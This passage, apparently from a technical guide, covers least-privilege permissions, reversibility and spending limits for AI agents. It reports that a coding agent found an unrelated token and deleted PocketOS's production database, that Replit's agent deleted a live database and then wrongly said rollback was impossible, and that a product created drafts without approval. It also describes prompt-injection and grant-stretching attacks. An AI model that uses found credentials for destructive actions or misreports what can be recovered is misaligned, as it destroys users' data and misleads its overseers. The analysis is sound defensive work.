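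For the bulk closure, the company could define a type whose identifier refers to a stored list of 1,240 account numbers. The list has to stay fixed after approval, or the agent could edit the list to change which accounts the token covers.

Requests in this form still need careful reading, because one that lists several values in several fields covers every combination of them. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a request for "read" and "write" access to "contacts" and "photos" gives the program four rights. A program that needs only to read contacts and write photos should send a separate object for each. The standard has no general method for deciding whether one request is broader than another, because each service defines its own fields.

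Vuppala combines the two standards in the dashboard case. The system records the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and a single permitted action, submitting one request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. As he points out, neither standard determines what a user may delegate, so the company has to decide that.

### Finding the smallest sufficient set of permissions

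Someone also has to work out how much access a task needs, and leaving that choice to the agent is risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, uses the services' documentation to calculate which permission scopes an agent's plan needs. It starts with a table of which scopes permit which methods. It places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the second permits everything the first does. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope lists the methods in it and searches for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers them all, where a scope's weight depends on how many methods it permits. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope prompts the user to grant them. It then checks each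 call and adds the real credential only if the call is within the granted permissions, so the agent never holds the credential.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately doesn't always give the smallest total. Suppose a task has to read a file and rename it. Scopes A and B permit four methods each, with reading in A and renaming in B. Scope C permits six, including both. Taking the narrowest scope for each step gives A and B, whose method counts add up to eight. C's count is six, so MiniScope would choose C.

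This calculation is flawed if it simply adds up the number of methods. If A and B have three methods in common, together they permit only five different methods, which is fewer than C. Adding their separate counts includes the shared methods twice and makes the smaller grant look larger. Xu avoids this by comparing the combined set of operations that each grant permits.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten widely used applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using tasks that a language model wrote. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took. They also gave language models the same tables and asked them to choose the scopes. Proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. On tasks that involved several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose permitted 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average. Those chosen by Qwen3-30B,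 a smaller open model, permitted 2.19 times as many. These figures treat MiniScope's solution as correct, so they can't reveal mistakes in how MiniScope scores scopes.

The method also found excess access in real products. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connecting to outside services with the permissions their tools needed. Six connections asked for too much:

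| Connection | Methods permitted | Methods permitted by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google's file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's permissions allowed it to change and delete emails and calendar events, although its interface advertised only reading. A user who relied on the product's description would have underestimated what a misled agent could do. (These are 2025 figures, and the companies may have changed the connections since.)

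Some tasks have no single smallest grant. In Xu's analysis, about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, had at least two sufficient grants that couldn't be reduced, each permitting something the other didn't. The figure for Google's services was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the permission tables, so real agents may face such choices more or less often.

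Xu also had six frontier models choose from lists of sufficient grants. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a grant that couldn't be reduced. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which include the number of operations and the number that change data. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. In the BigQuery case, the approver could then choose between a narrower credential that can change data and a wider one that can only read it.

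Even the smallest set of scopes allows many different calls. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop an attacker who gets the agent to repeat a permitted call with different arguments. For example, after a user grants `accounts.close`, MiniScope would allow a call with a wider filter. It could check arguments too, but they chose broader permissions because users asked about every resource might approve everything without reading.

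### Permission settings in current products

Most people encounter these questions in the settings menu of an agent's app. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence what an agent may do. They then tried the permission settings of five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

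The proposals tended to focus on three aims: sparing users effort, stating permissions with formal precision, and enforcing them through ordinary software or the user's decision instead of a model's judgment. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which matters when a credential allows more than its owner thought.

The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user often or to rely on an automatic reviewer, a language model that approves actions in the user's place. Users can barely see or control the reviewer's decisions. In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give that approval in advance. They found no permission settings in agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

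Claude had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude still created one without asking, and the browser's log showed the call marked as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm until someone sends it, but users could prevent unapproved calls only by blocking the tool entirely. Codex disclosed its automatic reviewer more clearly. The reviewer was off by default, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

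Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from the outside, in a small number of sessions. Their findings are good evidence that particular behaviours occurred, but not of how often they occur.

A setting of this kind may also leave the credential unchanged. If the runtime blocks deletions but the token still permits them, any call that bypasses the runtime is unprotected. Michael and Roesner cite a related study by Zhang and Wang, who examined 18 web agents and found that the permissions that took effect were broader than the ones users chose. An approval screen that presented the user's settings as the credential's limits would give false reassurance.

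### The Railway deletion

An incident at PocketOS shows what can happen when an agent finds a credential that nobody meant it to use. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses, and it kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The main accounts come from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and from Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

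According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage). It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

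PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway let users undo deletions made through its website for 48 hours, but deletions made through its API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

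Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. But Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one for a single project that can be limited to one environment. He says the token in this case was the broadest type, which covers the whole account, and concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The limits he describes restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token limited to PocketOS's production environment might still have been able to delete the volume, even though Crane needed the token only for domains.

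A credential display would probably have helped most when Crane created the token. It could have shown him that the token could delete any volume in the account, including production data. He writes that he would never have stored the token had he known this. People can be wrong about what they would have done, but this decision would have been easy to change because he needed the token only for domains.

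A display at the moment of deletion could have shown that the token covered the whole account and that the runtime hadn't supplied it for this task. Either fact would be a good reason to refuse. But the display wouldn't have shown what the volume held, because the request identified it only by a string of letters and numbers. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. An approver would have needed the runtime to look up the volume and report that it held the production database and its backups.

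The runtime might not have been able to produce the display. It can show the scope of the credentials it manages, but this token was text that the agent had found in a file and put into a command. To describe it, the runtime would have had to recognise the text as a token and query Railway for its permissions. Crane also describes no step at which anyone was asked to approve the request.

The newsletter NextGen Operator adds that an approval gate on deletions wouldn't have caught the agent's earlier search for a token, which only read files. A company can address that by keeping tokens out of files the agent can read, and by having the runtime stop whenever a command contains a credential the runtime didn't supply.

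### The credential behind the account closure

For the 1,240 accounts, the runtime could show the credential in its own part of the approval screen:

```
Key:             support-agent, supplied by the runtime
Acting for:      not recorded
Key can:         read, edit and delete any of 52,000 accounts
Task needs:      close 1,240 listed accounts
Expires:         never
Narrower option: these 1,240 accounts only, for 10 minutes
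```

The "Acting for" line is needed because the agent uses its own key, so the support system's log will record that the agent closed the accounts but not that the manager asked for it. The "Key can" line lists the key's effective permissions, including the right to delete that the agent inherited from the "account operations" group. If the runtime can't determine these permissions, it should write "not determined" rather than substitute the name of a role or scope.

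The 52,000 figure will be the same on every request, so the last line gives the approver a way to reduce it. The runtime could offer the narrower key whenever the current one allows far more than the task needs, or use it automatically so the approver has one less decision to make. With the narrower key, the agent could still close the 38 paying customers' accounts, because they are on the list, but it couldn't affect the 50,760 accounts that aren't.

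## Whether an action can be undone or held for review

Even with the narrower key, the approver could overlook the 38 paying customers, and the harm would then depend on what the company could recover.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale for how well people or software can undo an agent's tool calls. They count a change as exactly restorable only under three conditions:

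- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An attempt to undo an action can fail because a single requirement isn't met. An audit log might contain every detail of a deleted account, but the agent can't use it to restore the account if only an administrator can write to the accounts table. An online shop can correct a wrong price in seconds, but some customers may already have bought at that price.

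The scale has five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a customer's record |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an equivalent state that the owner accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | Creating a database table, which someone can delete again but which may leave a trace |
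| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access rights also belong here | Revoking a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a confidential file to a stranger |

A class applies to a particular actor. A deletion that an administrator can reverse in a minute may be R3 for an agent that has to ask her. The class also assumes that the tool works as intended.

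Disclosure is always R4, although Waghmare and Sufi let a company lower the class of many other actions by documenting a way to recover from them. A company can delete its stored copy of a message, but the recipient has still read it. Changing a password that was published by mistake limits the harm but doesn't make the old password secret again.

They make an exception for incidental notifications. If a program changes a record and also notifies someone, they classify the call by how recoverable the record is. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification may choose a higher class.

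A call with several effects takes the reversibility class of the effect that is hardest to undo. If an agent edits nine backed-up files and emails a tenth to a stranger, averaging the effects would make the call look mostly reversible. An approver might then allow it on the assumption that any mistake could be fixed later, but the email can't be undone.

Reversibility is separate from severity. Sending a customer a thank-you note is R4 but almost always harmless, while an R2 action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

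### What MCP's tool hints leave out

The annotations that MCP servers attach to their tools could supply these classes, since they include hints that a tool is read-only, destructive or open-world. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the defaults are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that a tool without annotations makes changes, may be destructive, and reaches external systems.

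Clients have to treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers chose to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much to rely on it. As of March 2026, they knew of no MCP client that displayed the annotations in its approval prompts.

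Even an accurate hint about whether a tool is destructive doesn't show whether its action can be undone. Model Context Protocol's documentation contrasts destructive updates with additive ones. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server could accurately mark that tool as non-destructive, although nobody can take the email back. Deleting a file is destructive, but a version history might make the deletion easy to reverse.

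The hints also stay the same whatever the arguments. Model Context Protocol's working group on the subject has not decided whether to add annotations that can change between calls.

To see how much the hints miss, Waghmare and Sufi compared them with their own registry, which gives a draft class to each of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They translated the hints into classes as follows:

1. A read-only tool is R0.
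2. Any other tool that reaches outside systems is R4.
3. Of the remaining tools, the destructive ones are R3 and the others R1.

No combination of hints produces R2, because none of them can express compensation. Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 tools. The class implied by the hints differed from the draft label for 118 of them (24.5%), and was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Ten tools with a draft label of R4 had hints that marked them as read-only. If the draft labels are right, these are the most dangerous errors in the comparison, because a client that skipped the prompt for read-only tools would run them without approval.

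### How reliable the labels are

The draft labels aren't a firm standard either. Waghmare and Sufi wrote them with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, again with AI help. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His rating matched the draft for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six.

This check wasn't independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some of the proposed ratings were wrong. For example, the AI rated a browser search tool R0 without accounting for an option that writes the results to a file.

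Sufi confirmed 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved 15 of the R1 tools to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. A wrong R1 label could also do the most damage, because R1 is the label that might lead someone to let an agent act first and check the result later.

Part of the disagreement came from assumptions missing from the labels, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would carry out the recovery. An approval screen showing only "R1" would hide those assumptions. A statement such as "The agent can restore the previous version until 6 November" is more useful because the approver can check it.

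### How often agents do something irreversible

In the registry, 115 of the 536 tools (about one in five) have a draft label of R4. The registry lists tools that agents could use, so this share doesn't measure how often agents use R4 tools.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions in actual use. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents through its public API. Claude classified each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that accompanied it. It judged 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

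This is probably the best available figure, but it has several weaknesses. Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, though it checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could. Claude couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests, and the sample covers only one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times in one task, which makes the irreversible share look smaller.

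The estimate is also per call, and Anthropic had no reliable way to group calls into tasks. If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread evenly and an agent made 100 calls per task, the chance of at least one in a task would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer support, so the 0.8% figure may not apply to a support company's own agent.

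### When undoing one change erases another

An R1 or R2 label depends on a working recovery procedure. Waghmare and Sufi tested several procedures, which often failed once someone else had worked on the same file or database.

In the file experiment, the test software saved a copy of a text file before an agent edited it. In some versions, a colleague then edited the file too. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways to remove the agent's edit: restoring the saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did, and using a three-way merge. The merge compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and in its current state, then tries to remove only what the agent changed.

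| After the agent's edit | Restore the copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left for a person | File left for a person |

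Each result was the same for all four test files. When a colleague had edited the file, restoring the copy destroyed the colleague's work but made the file identical to the original, which is the obvious test of a successful undo. Software that checked only for that match would have reported success.

The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to its starting state but also erased the row. Even with no added rows, deleting a table with automatic numbering left behind an empty internal table, so Waghmare and Sufi label table creation R2 rather than R1.

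Updates to existing records had a different problem. The tool saved each update permanently before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK` command had nothing to roll back. Recovery was possible if the test software had saved the old value and restored it under a condition. For a customer account, such a command might look like this:

```
UPDATE accounts SET plan = 'trial'
WHERE id = 20417 AND plan = 'closed'
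```

If a colleague has since changed the plan to "paid", the account no longer matches the condition, so the command does nothing. In the tests, this kind of update restored the old value when nobody else had changed the record and did not overwrite a colleague's newer value.

The usual way to undo a Git commit, called a soft reset, takes the branch back one version. This worked for ordinary commits. But when a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. When the agent's commit completed a pending merge of two branches, the reset restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to record the merge. These results show that the draft label for `git_commit`, R1, needs conditions.

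Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether reopening a closed tab with the browser's own restore function brings back text that a user had typed into a web page but not submitted. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty box. None of the three recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting. When the page saved a local copy after every change to a plain text box, all three recovered the text. The setups differed in more than the browser, so the results aren't a fair ranking of browsers, but they do show that closing a tab has no single reversibility class.

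These experiments all used small, artificial files and pages chosen to test particular claims, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in ordinary work. The colleague's edit was also always finished before the recovery began. Two programs writing at the same moment could cause further problems.

### Searching for an inverse action

A runtime can look for the steps that would undo a proposed call instead of storing a label for each tool. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for these steps before the call runs.

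POLAR relies on a human-written list of ways to reverse each tool's effects. The list distinguishes five cases: an exact inverse, an inverse that works only within some limit, compensation with a loss, permanent consumption of something, and an effect on an outside system. When an agent proposes a call, POLAR looks up the possible inverses, checks their conditions against the current records and assembles them into a recovery sequence.

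Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. For an exact inverse, the score is the list writer's confidence in it. Compensation also counts what is lost:

score = confidence × (1 − loss)

Suppose an agent is about to cancel a flight, and the list includes rebooking as compensation with a confidence of 0.95. If the loss from fees has a weight of 0.1, the score is 0.855. With a weight of 0.2, it is 0.76. In the tests, POLAR refused any call that scored below 0.80 or had no complete recovery sequence, so it would allow the cancellation at 0.855 and refuse it at 0.76. Permanent consumption and outside effects score 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, much as the worst effect sets the class in Waghmare and Sufi's scale.

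Kang and colleagues tried this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models as the agent. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the airline score rose from 0.351 to 0.462. With the larger gpt-oss-120B, the shop score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had blocked that model 150 times from returning delivered items, though a return may be what the customer wants.

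Another test makes it hard to credit even the gains to POLAR's search for an undo. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The task score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

The recovery sequence might be more useful on an approval screen than as grounds for refusal. An approver who reads "To undo: rebook the same flight, for a fee" can judge whether that is good enough. But POLAR doesn't test whether the sequence would work. It could well propose a soft reset to undo a commit, which would remove the wrong commit if a colleague had made another one since.

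### The Replit rollback

An approver shouldn't rely on the agent's assessment of what can be recovered. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted user Jason Lemkin's live database, then reported that a rollback would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data himself and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

The agent had told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post from 19 July, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, he wrote: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

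If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started to rebuild the records by hand. A later rollback would then have erased that work, just as restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's paragraph. The Stack reports that, by Replit's description, a rollback reverts the user's own edits as well as the agent's, along with database changes and the conversation.

In this case the agent was too pessimistic. Falsely claiming before a deletion that a backup exists would be worse, because it could persuade someone to approve the deletion. The runtime should check whether a backup exists with the platform that holds the data, for example by requesting the date of the latest backup, and show when it checked.

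According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation and the planning mode should stop some mistakes from reaching live data, and better rollback helps repair the ones that do.

### Designing actions that people can review or reverse

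The same task can be reversible or irreversible depending on how engineers build the tool. They can hold an effect until somebody reviews it, or keep the old state so the change can be undone.

Drafts are the simplest way to hold an action for review. The agent saves an email as a draft, and a person reads it and presses "send". The reviewer sees the actual recipients and text, so nobody has to predict them.

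A pull request holds an agent's code changes for review. The agent makes its changes on a separate branch of the project, and a reviewer sees which lines it added and removed. The main version changes only when someone merges the branch. In some projects, merging also releases the new version to customers automatically, so the reviewer is approving a release as well as an edit.

With delayed sending, the runtime queues a message and sends it after a set time unless someone cancels it. This helps only if someone notices the mistake before the message is sent. A 30-second delay is long enough for a sender who immediately spots a wrong address, but too short if someone discovers the next morning that the list of customers was wrong.

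Soft deletion keeps a record but marks it as deleted and hides it until a separate program erases it after a fixed period. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore the record by removing the mark. This works only if the data belonging to the record is also soft-deleted. It also protects only deletions made through routes that use it. Railway's undo period, for example, didn't cover the API request that deleted PocketOS's data. An approver needs to know the undo period for the route the agent will use.

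A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state from just before an action. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes checkpointing a general principle for agents, with a runtime that saves a checkpoint before any destructive action so that it can roll the change back. Checkpointing runs in a separate process from the agent because Fokou assumes an attacker may control the agent. The checkpoint also has to be stored somewhere the action can't reach, unlike PocketOS's backups.

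Restoring a checkpoint can't reverse effects that have already left the system, and it can cause an agent to repeat them. Suppose an agent pays 600 refunds, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint taken before the first payment. It has no record of the refunds and may pay them again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses that record to restrict what an agent may retry after a restore.

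None of these designs suits every action. tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026) argues that actions at different levels of reversibility need different controls, and that a system that treats them all alike will either make low-risk actions tedious or leave high-risk ones unprotected. A private file edit needs little more than a saved copy. An email to customers can't be undone after it arrives, so the only real protection is to hold it as a draft or delay sending it.

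### What the company could get back after the closure

For the 1,240 accounts, suppose the invented company's system soft-deletes account records and keeps them for 30 days. Nobody extended this to the files, so the system erases them at once, and it has no backup of them. The runtime could then give the approver this list:

| Effect | Class | Who could reverse it, and until when | What would remain |
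|---|---|---|---|
| 1,240 account records deleted | R1 for 30 days, then R4 | The agent or an administrator, for 30 days | A period without access |
| 4,960 files deleted | R4 | Nobody | The loss of every file |
| 1,240 emails sent | R4 | Nobody | Customers have read that their accounts are closed |
| 1,240 refunds paid | R2 | The company, by giving back the credit | Up to $14,880 that customers keep |
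| Changes in the partner's system | Unknown, treated as R4 | Not determined | Not determined |

The whole request is class R4 because of the files. It would still be R4 if the company saved every file and only the emails were permanent.

The R1 class for the account records relies on the exception for incidental notifications. A stricter reviewer would choose a higher class because the customers and the partner company learn of the closure immediately. R1 also depends on the agent's current key, which lets it edit accounts and therefore restore them. If the narrower key permits only closing accounts and expires after 10 minutes, an administrator has to restore them instead, which raises the class to R3 by Waghmare and Sufi's definition. The higher class would be a poor reason to keep the broad key, though, because an administrator can still reopen the accounts and the agent can do much less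 damage with the narrower key.

Refunds are R2 only if the company accepts the cost of restoring a customer's $12 credit and letting them keep the $12 refund, which would total $14,880 for all customers. Recovering the money instead is R3, because the company would have to ask each customer to pay again.

Restoring a closed account could also conflict with a newer one. A customer who receives the closure email might open a new account with the same address and upload files to it. Before restoring the old account, the system should check for a new one and let a person resolve any conflict.

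The company could make most of this reversible by changing the tool to keep the files for the same 30 days as the records, and to hold the refunds and the partner's notices until that period ends. If somebody noticed the 38 paying customers on the third day, an administrator could reopen their accounts with the files intact, and no refunds would have been sent.

Holding the emails for 30 days as well would be a mistake. The paying customers are the people most likely to notice that the closure is wrong, and they can't object until they hear about it. It would be better to send the email before the closure, as a warning with a date and a button to keep the account. The company still couldn't take the email back, but the 38 customers would have a chance to stop the closure before they lost anything.

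## Budgets and effects that build up over several steps

An action that is harmless once can do damage when an agent repeats it many times. Suppose the support agent closes the 1,240 trial accounts one at a time, refunding each, and the company lets it pay any refund below $50 without approval. The refunds average $12 and are all below $50, so no approver sees them, and the company pays out $14,880 for a task the manager had budgeted at $5,000. Requiring approval for every refund wouldn't help much, because the approver would see 1,240 small, reasonable requests, none of which would show the total.

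### Limits on an action, a task and a period

A company can limit an agent's spending at three levels:

- A per-action limit caps a single payment, such as $50 for one refund.
- A per-task limit caps everything the agent spends on one job, such as $5,000 for tidying up the trial accounts.
- A per-period limit caps spending across all tasks in a day or a month, such as $20,000 a month for all refunds.

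An agent can get around a per-action limit by splitting a large payment into small ones, and around a per-task limit by starting a new task. A monthly limit would cap the total in both cases, but on its own it would let one faulty task spend the whole month's budget.

To enforce a task or period limit, the runtime checks a running total before each payment:

completed + pending + proposed ≤ limit

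Pending payments are ones that the runtime has sent or scheduled but that haven't gone through yet. Suppose every refund is $12. The payment provider has confirmed 390 refunds ($4,680), and another 26 ($312) are pending. The next refund would bring the total to $5,004, so the runtime refuses it. A check that ignored pending refunds would calculate a total of $4,692 and allow the refund.

If the runtime checks the total, pays, and only then records the payment, two simultaneous refunds can both be checked against the same old total and together exceed the limit. The runtime should therefore check the limit and reserve the money in one step, before paying. It records the reserved money as spent when the provider confirms the refund, and releases it if the provider refuses. If the provider doesn't respond, the runtime should keep the reservation, because the refund may have gone through. A retry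 should use the same reservation and payment number, or the company may pay the customer twice.

Some payment software already works this way. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* describes an interface that subtracts scheduled payments from an agent's remaining budget. Otherwise, the agent could schedule a payment that the system would reject on its due date. The interface also reports each payee's limit separately from the agent's overall limit, since an agent can stay within every payee's limit and still exceed the overall one. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes a command-line tool that keeps a single cost ledger and blocks any payment that would take a task over its cap.

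The total should include fees. If the payment provider charged 30 cents per refund, the 1,240 refunds would cost another $372.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) adds a limit on how quickly effects can accumulate. Its approval system, ASU, tracks everything an agent does for a user except reading. By default, if an agent exceeds five such effects or $200 within 10 minutes, ASU asks the user for a new approval, and earlier approvals don't count. This would stop a rapid series of refunds almost at once. But an agent that paid five refunds every 10 minutes would get through all 1,240 in about 41 hours without exceeding that limit, so the company would still need a task budget.

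### How AP2 mandates express limits

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases by agents. It puts spending limits in mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may pay.

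A closed mandate covers one specific purchase, which a user who is present can review and sign for. A user who won't be present instead signs an open mandate, which sets conditions. When the agent finds a purchase that seems to meet those conditions, it signs a closed mandate itself, and the merchant and the payment companies check that mandate against the user's conditions.

The user reviews and signs mandates on a screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the protocol assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

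AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set. The main ones are:

| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment |
| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times |
| Allowed payees | Which merchants the agent may pay |
| Execution date | When a payment may take place |

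A mandate can also have an expiry time. Suppose a user allows 12 monthly payments of up to $100 each, with a budget of $1,000. Ten payments of $100 use up the budget. An eleventh would still satisfy the amount range and the recurrence condition, but the payment companies should refuse it.

The budget applies to one mandate, so a user who signs three mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has authorised $3,000. Developers also have to be careful with units. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, and the budget's definition names a currency without specifying dollars or cents. A program that confused dollars and cents would set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

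### Why a budget needs a stored total

The signature on a mandate prevents anyone from changing the budget, but the mandate doesn't change as the agent spends, so it doesn't show how much has been spent. AP2 therefore requires whoever checks a payment to add the requested amount to all earlier payments under the mandate, compare the sum with the budget, and update the stored total after approving it.

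Kodathala and colleagues ran the checks in AP2's reference software and found that the budget limits total spending only if the developer who builds AP2 into a product records past use and supplies it to the check. Otherwise, two payments of $3,000 would both pass under a $5,000 budget, because each is below $5,000. The researchers attribute this to the integration and don't consider it a flaw in the signed mandate.

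FARIGATE, a gate for checking AP2 payments, records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them across payments, according to its documentation. An approver who saw "Budget: $5,000" could easily believe that the software would stop the agent at $5,000.

The total also has to cover every way the agent can pay. If a mandate allows both card payments and bank transfers, and different companies process them, each company may see only its own share of the spending.

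An agent could also use one open mandate for several purchases when the user meant to authorise only one. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. A misled agent might ignore that rule, so AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it. Payment companies may also reject overlapping mandates.

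AP2's payment mandates cover purchases from merchants, so the invented company couldn't use them to authorise refunds to customers. It could still apply the same budget rule in its own refund system.

### What a standing grant should state

An open mandate is a kind of standing grant, since it approves later payments that the user hasn't seen. A grant for the refunds might look like this:

```
Allow:        refunds of unused trial credit
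Recipients:   the 1,240 customers on the attached list
Each refund:  up to $50
Uses:         up to 1,240, one per customer
Total:        up to $5,000
Expires:      18:00 today
```

Each limit covers a case that the others miss. Without the limit on the total, the grant would allow 1,240 refunds of $50, or $62,000. Without the limit of one per customer, the agent could refund the same person repeatedly. Without the expiry time, the agent could still issue unused refunds, or be misled into issuing them, long after the manager had forgotten the task.

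A simple "allow similar actions" button is more likely to omit the recipient list than any other line. Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack called grant stretching, in which an agent reuses a grant to pay someone else or to pay a larger amount. In ASU, software outside the agent's control writes the grant from the action the user just approved. The grant fixes every detail of that action except amounts, which can vary up to a cap, and free text, which can vary up to a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. Each grant also covers only one tool and one session, and has limits on uses, total and time.

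Whether such grants improve safety depends on how carefully people approve them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to use a grant for a new recipient. One simulated approver checked the main details but sometimes missed a change. The attack succeeded 20% of the time when this approver reviewed each attempt as a new request, and never succeeded with grants. Another simulated approver approved 30% of requests without reading them. With that approver, grants raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered the grant's later uses. These results follow largely from the error rates the researchers chose, but they show why a request for a standing grant deserves more attention than a request for one action.

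The user should also be able to end a grant early. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates and notify them about payments made in their absence. Bernstein lets a user revoke a mandate by adding a signed entry to a list. Bernstein then blocks further actions under the mandate but keeps the original as proof of what the user authorised.

### Tracing where data came from

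An agent can also cause harm with data through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, the agent put raw invoice rows into `report.csv` for an auditor who was meant to get only totals. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the proposed action to earlier ones. Sending a file to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, visible in the call itself.

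Data has no obvious running total as money does, so the runtime needs lineage, a record of which data and files each item was made from. In Hossain and colleagues' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a monitor records lineage along with the agent's calls and their effects, and the agent can't edit this record. It links each file to the items it came from, the places the agent copied it to, and the people who received access.

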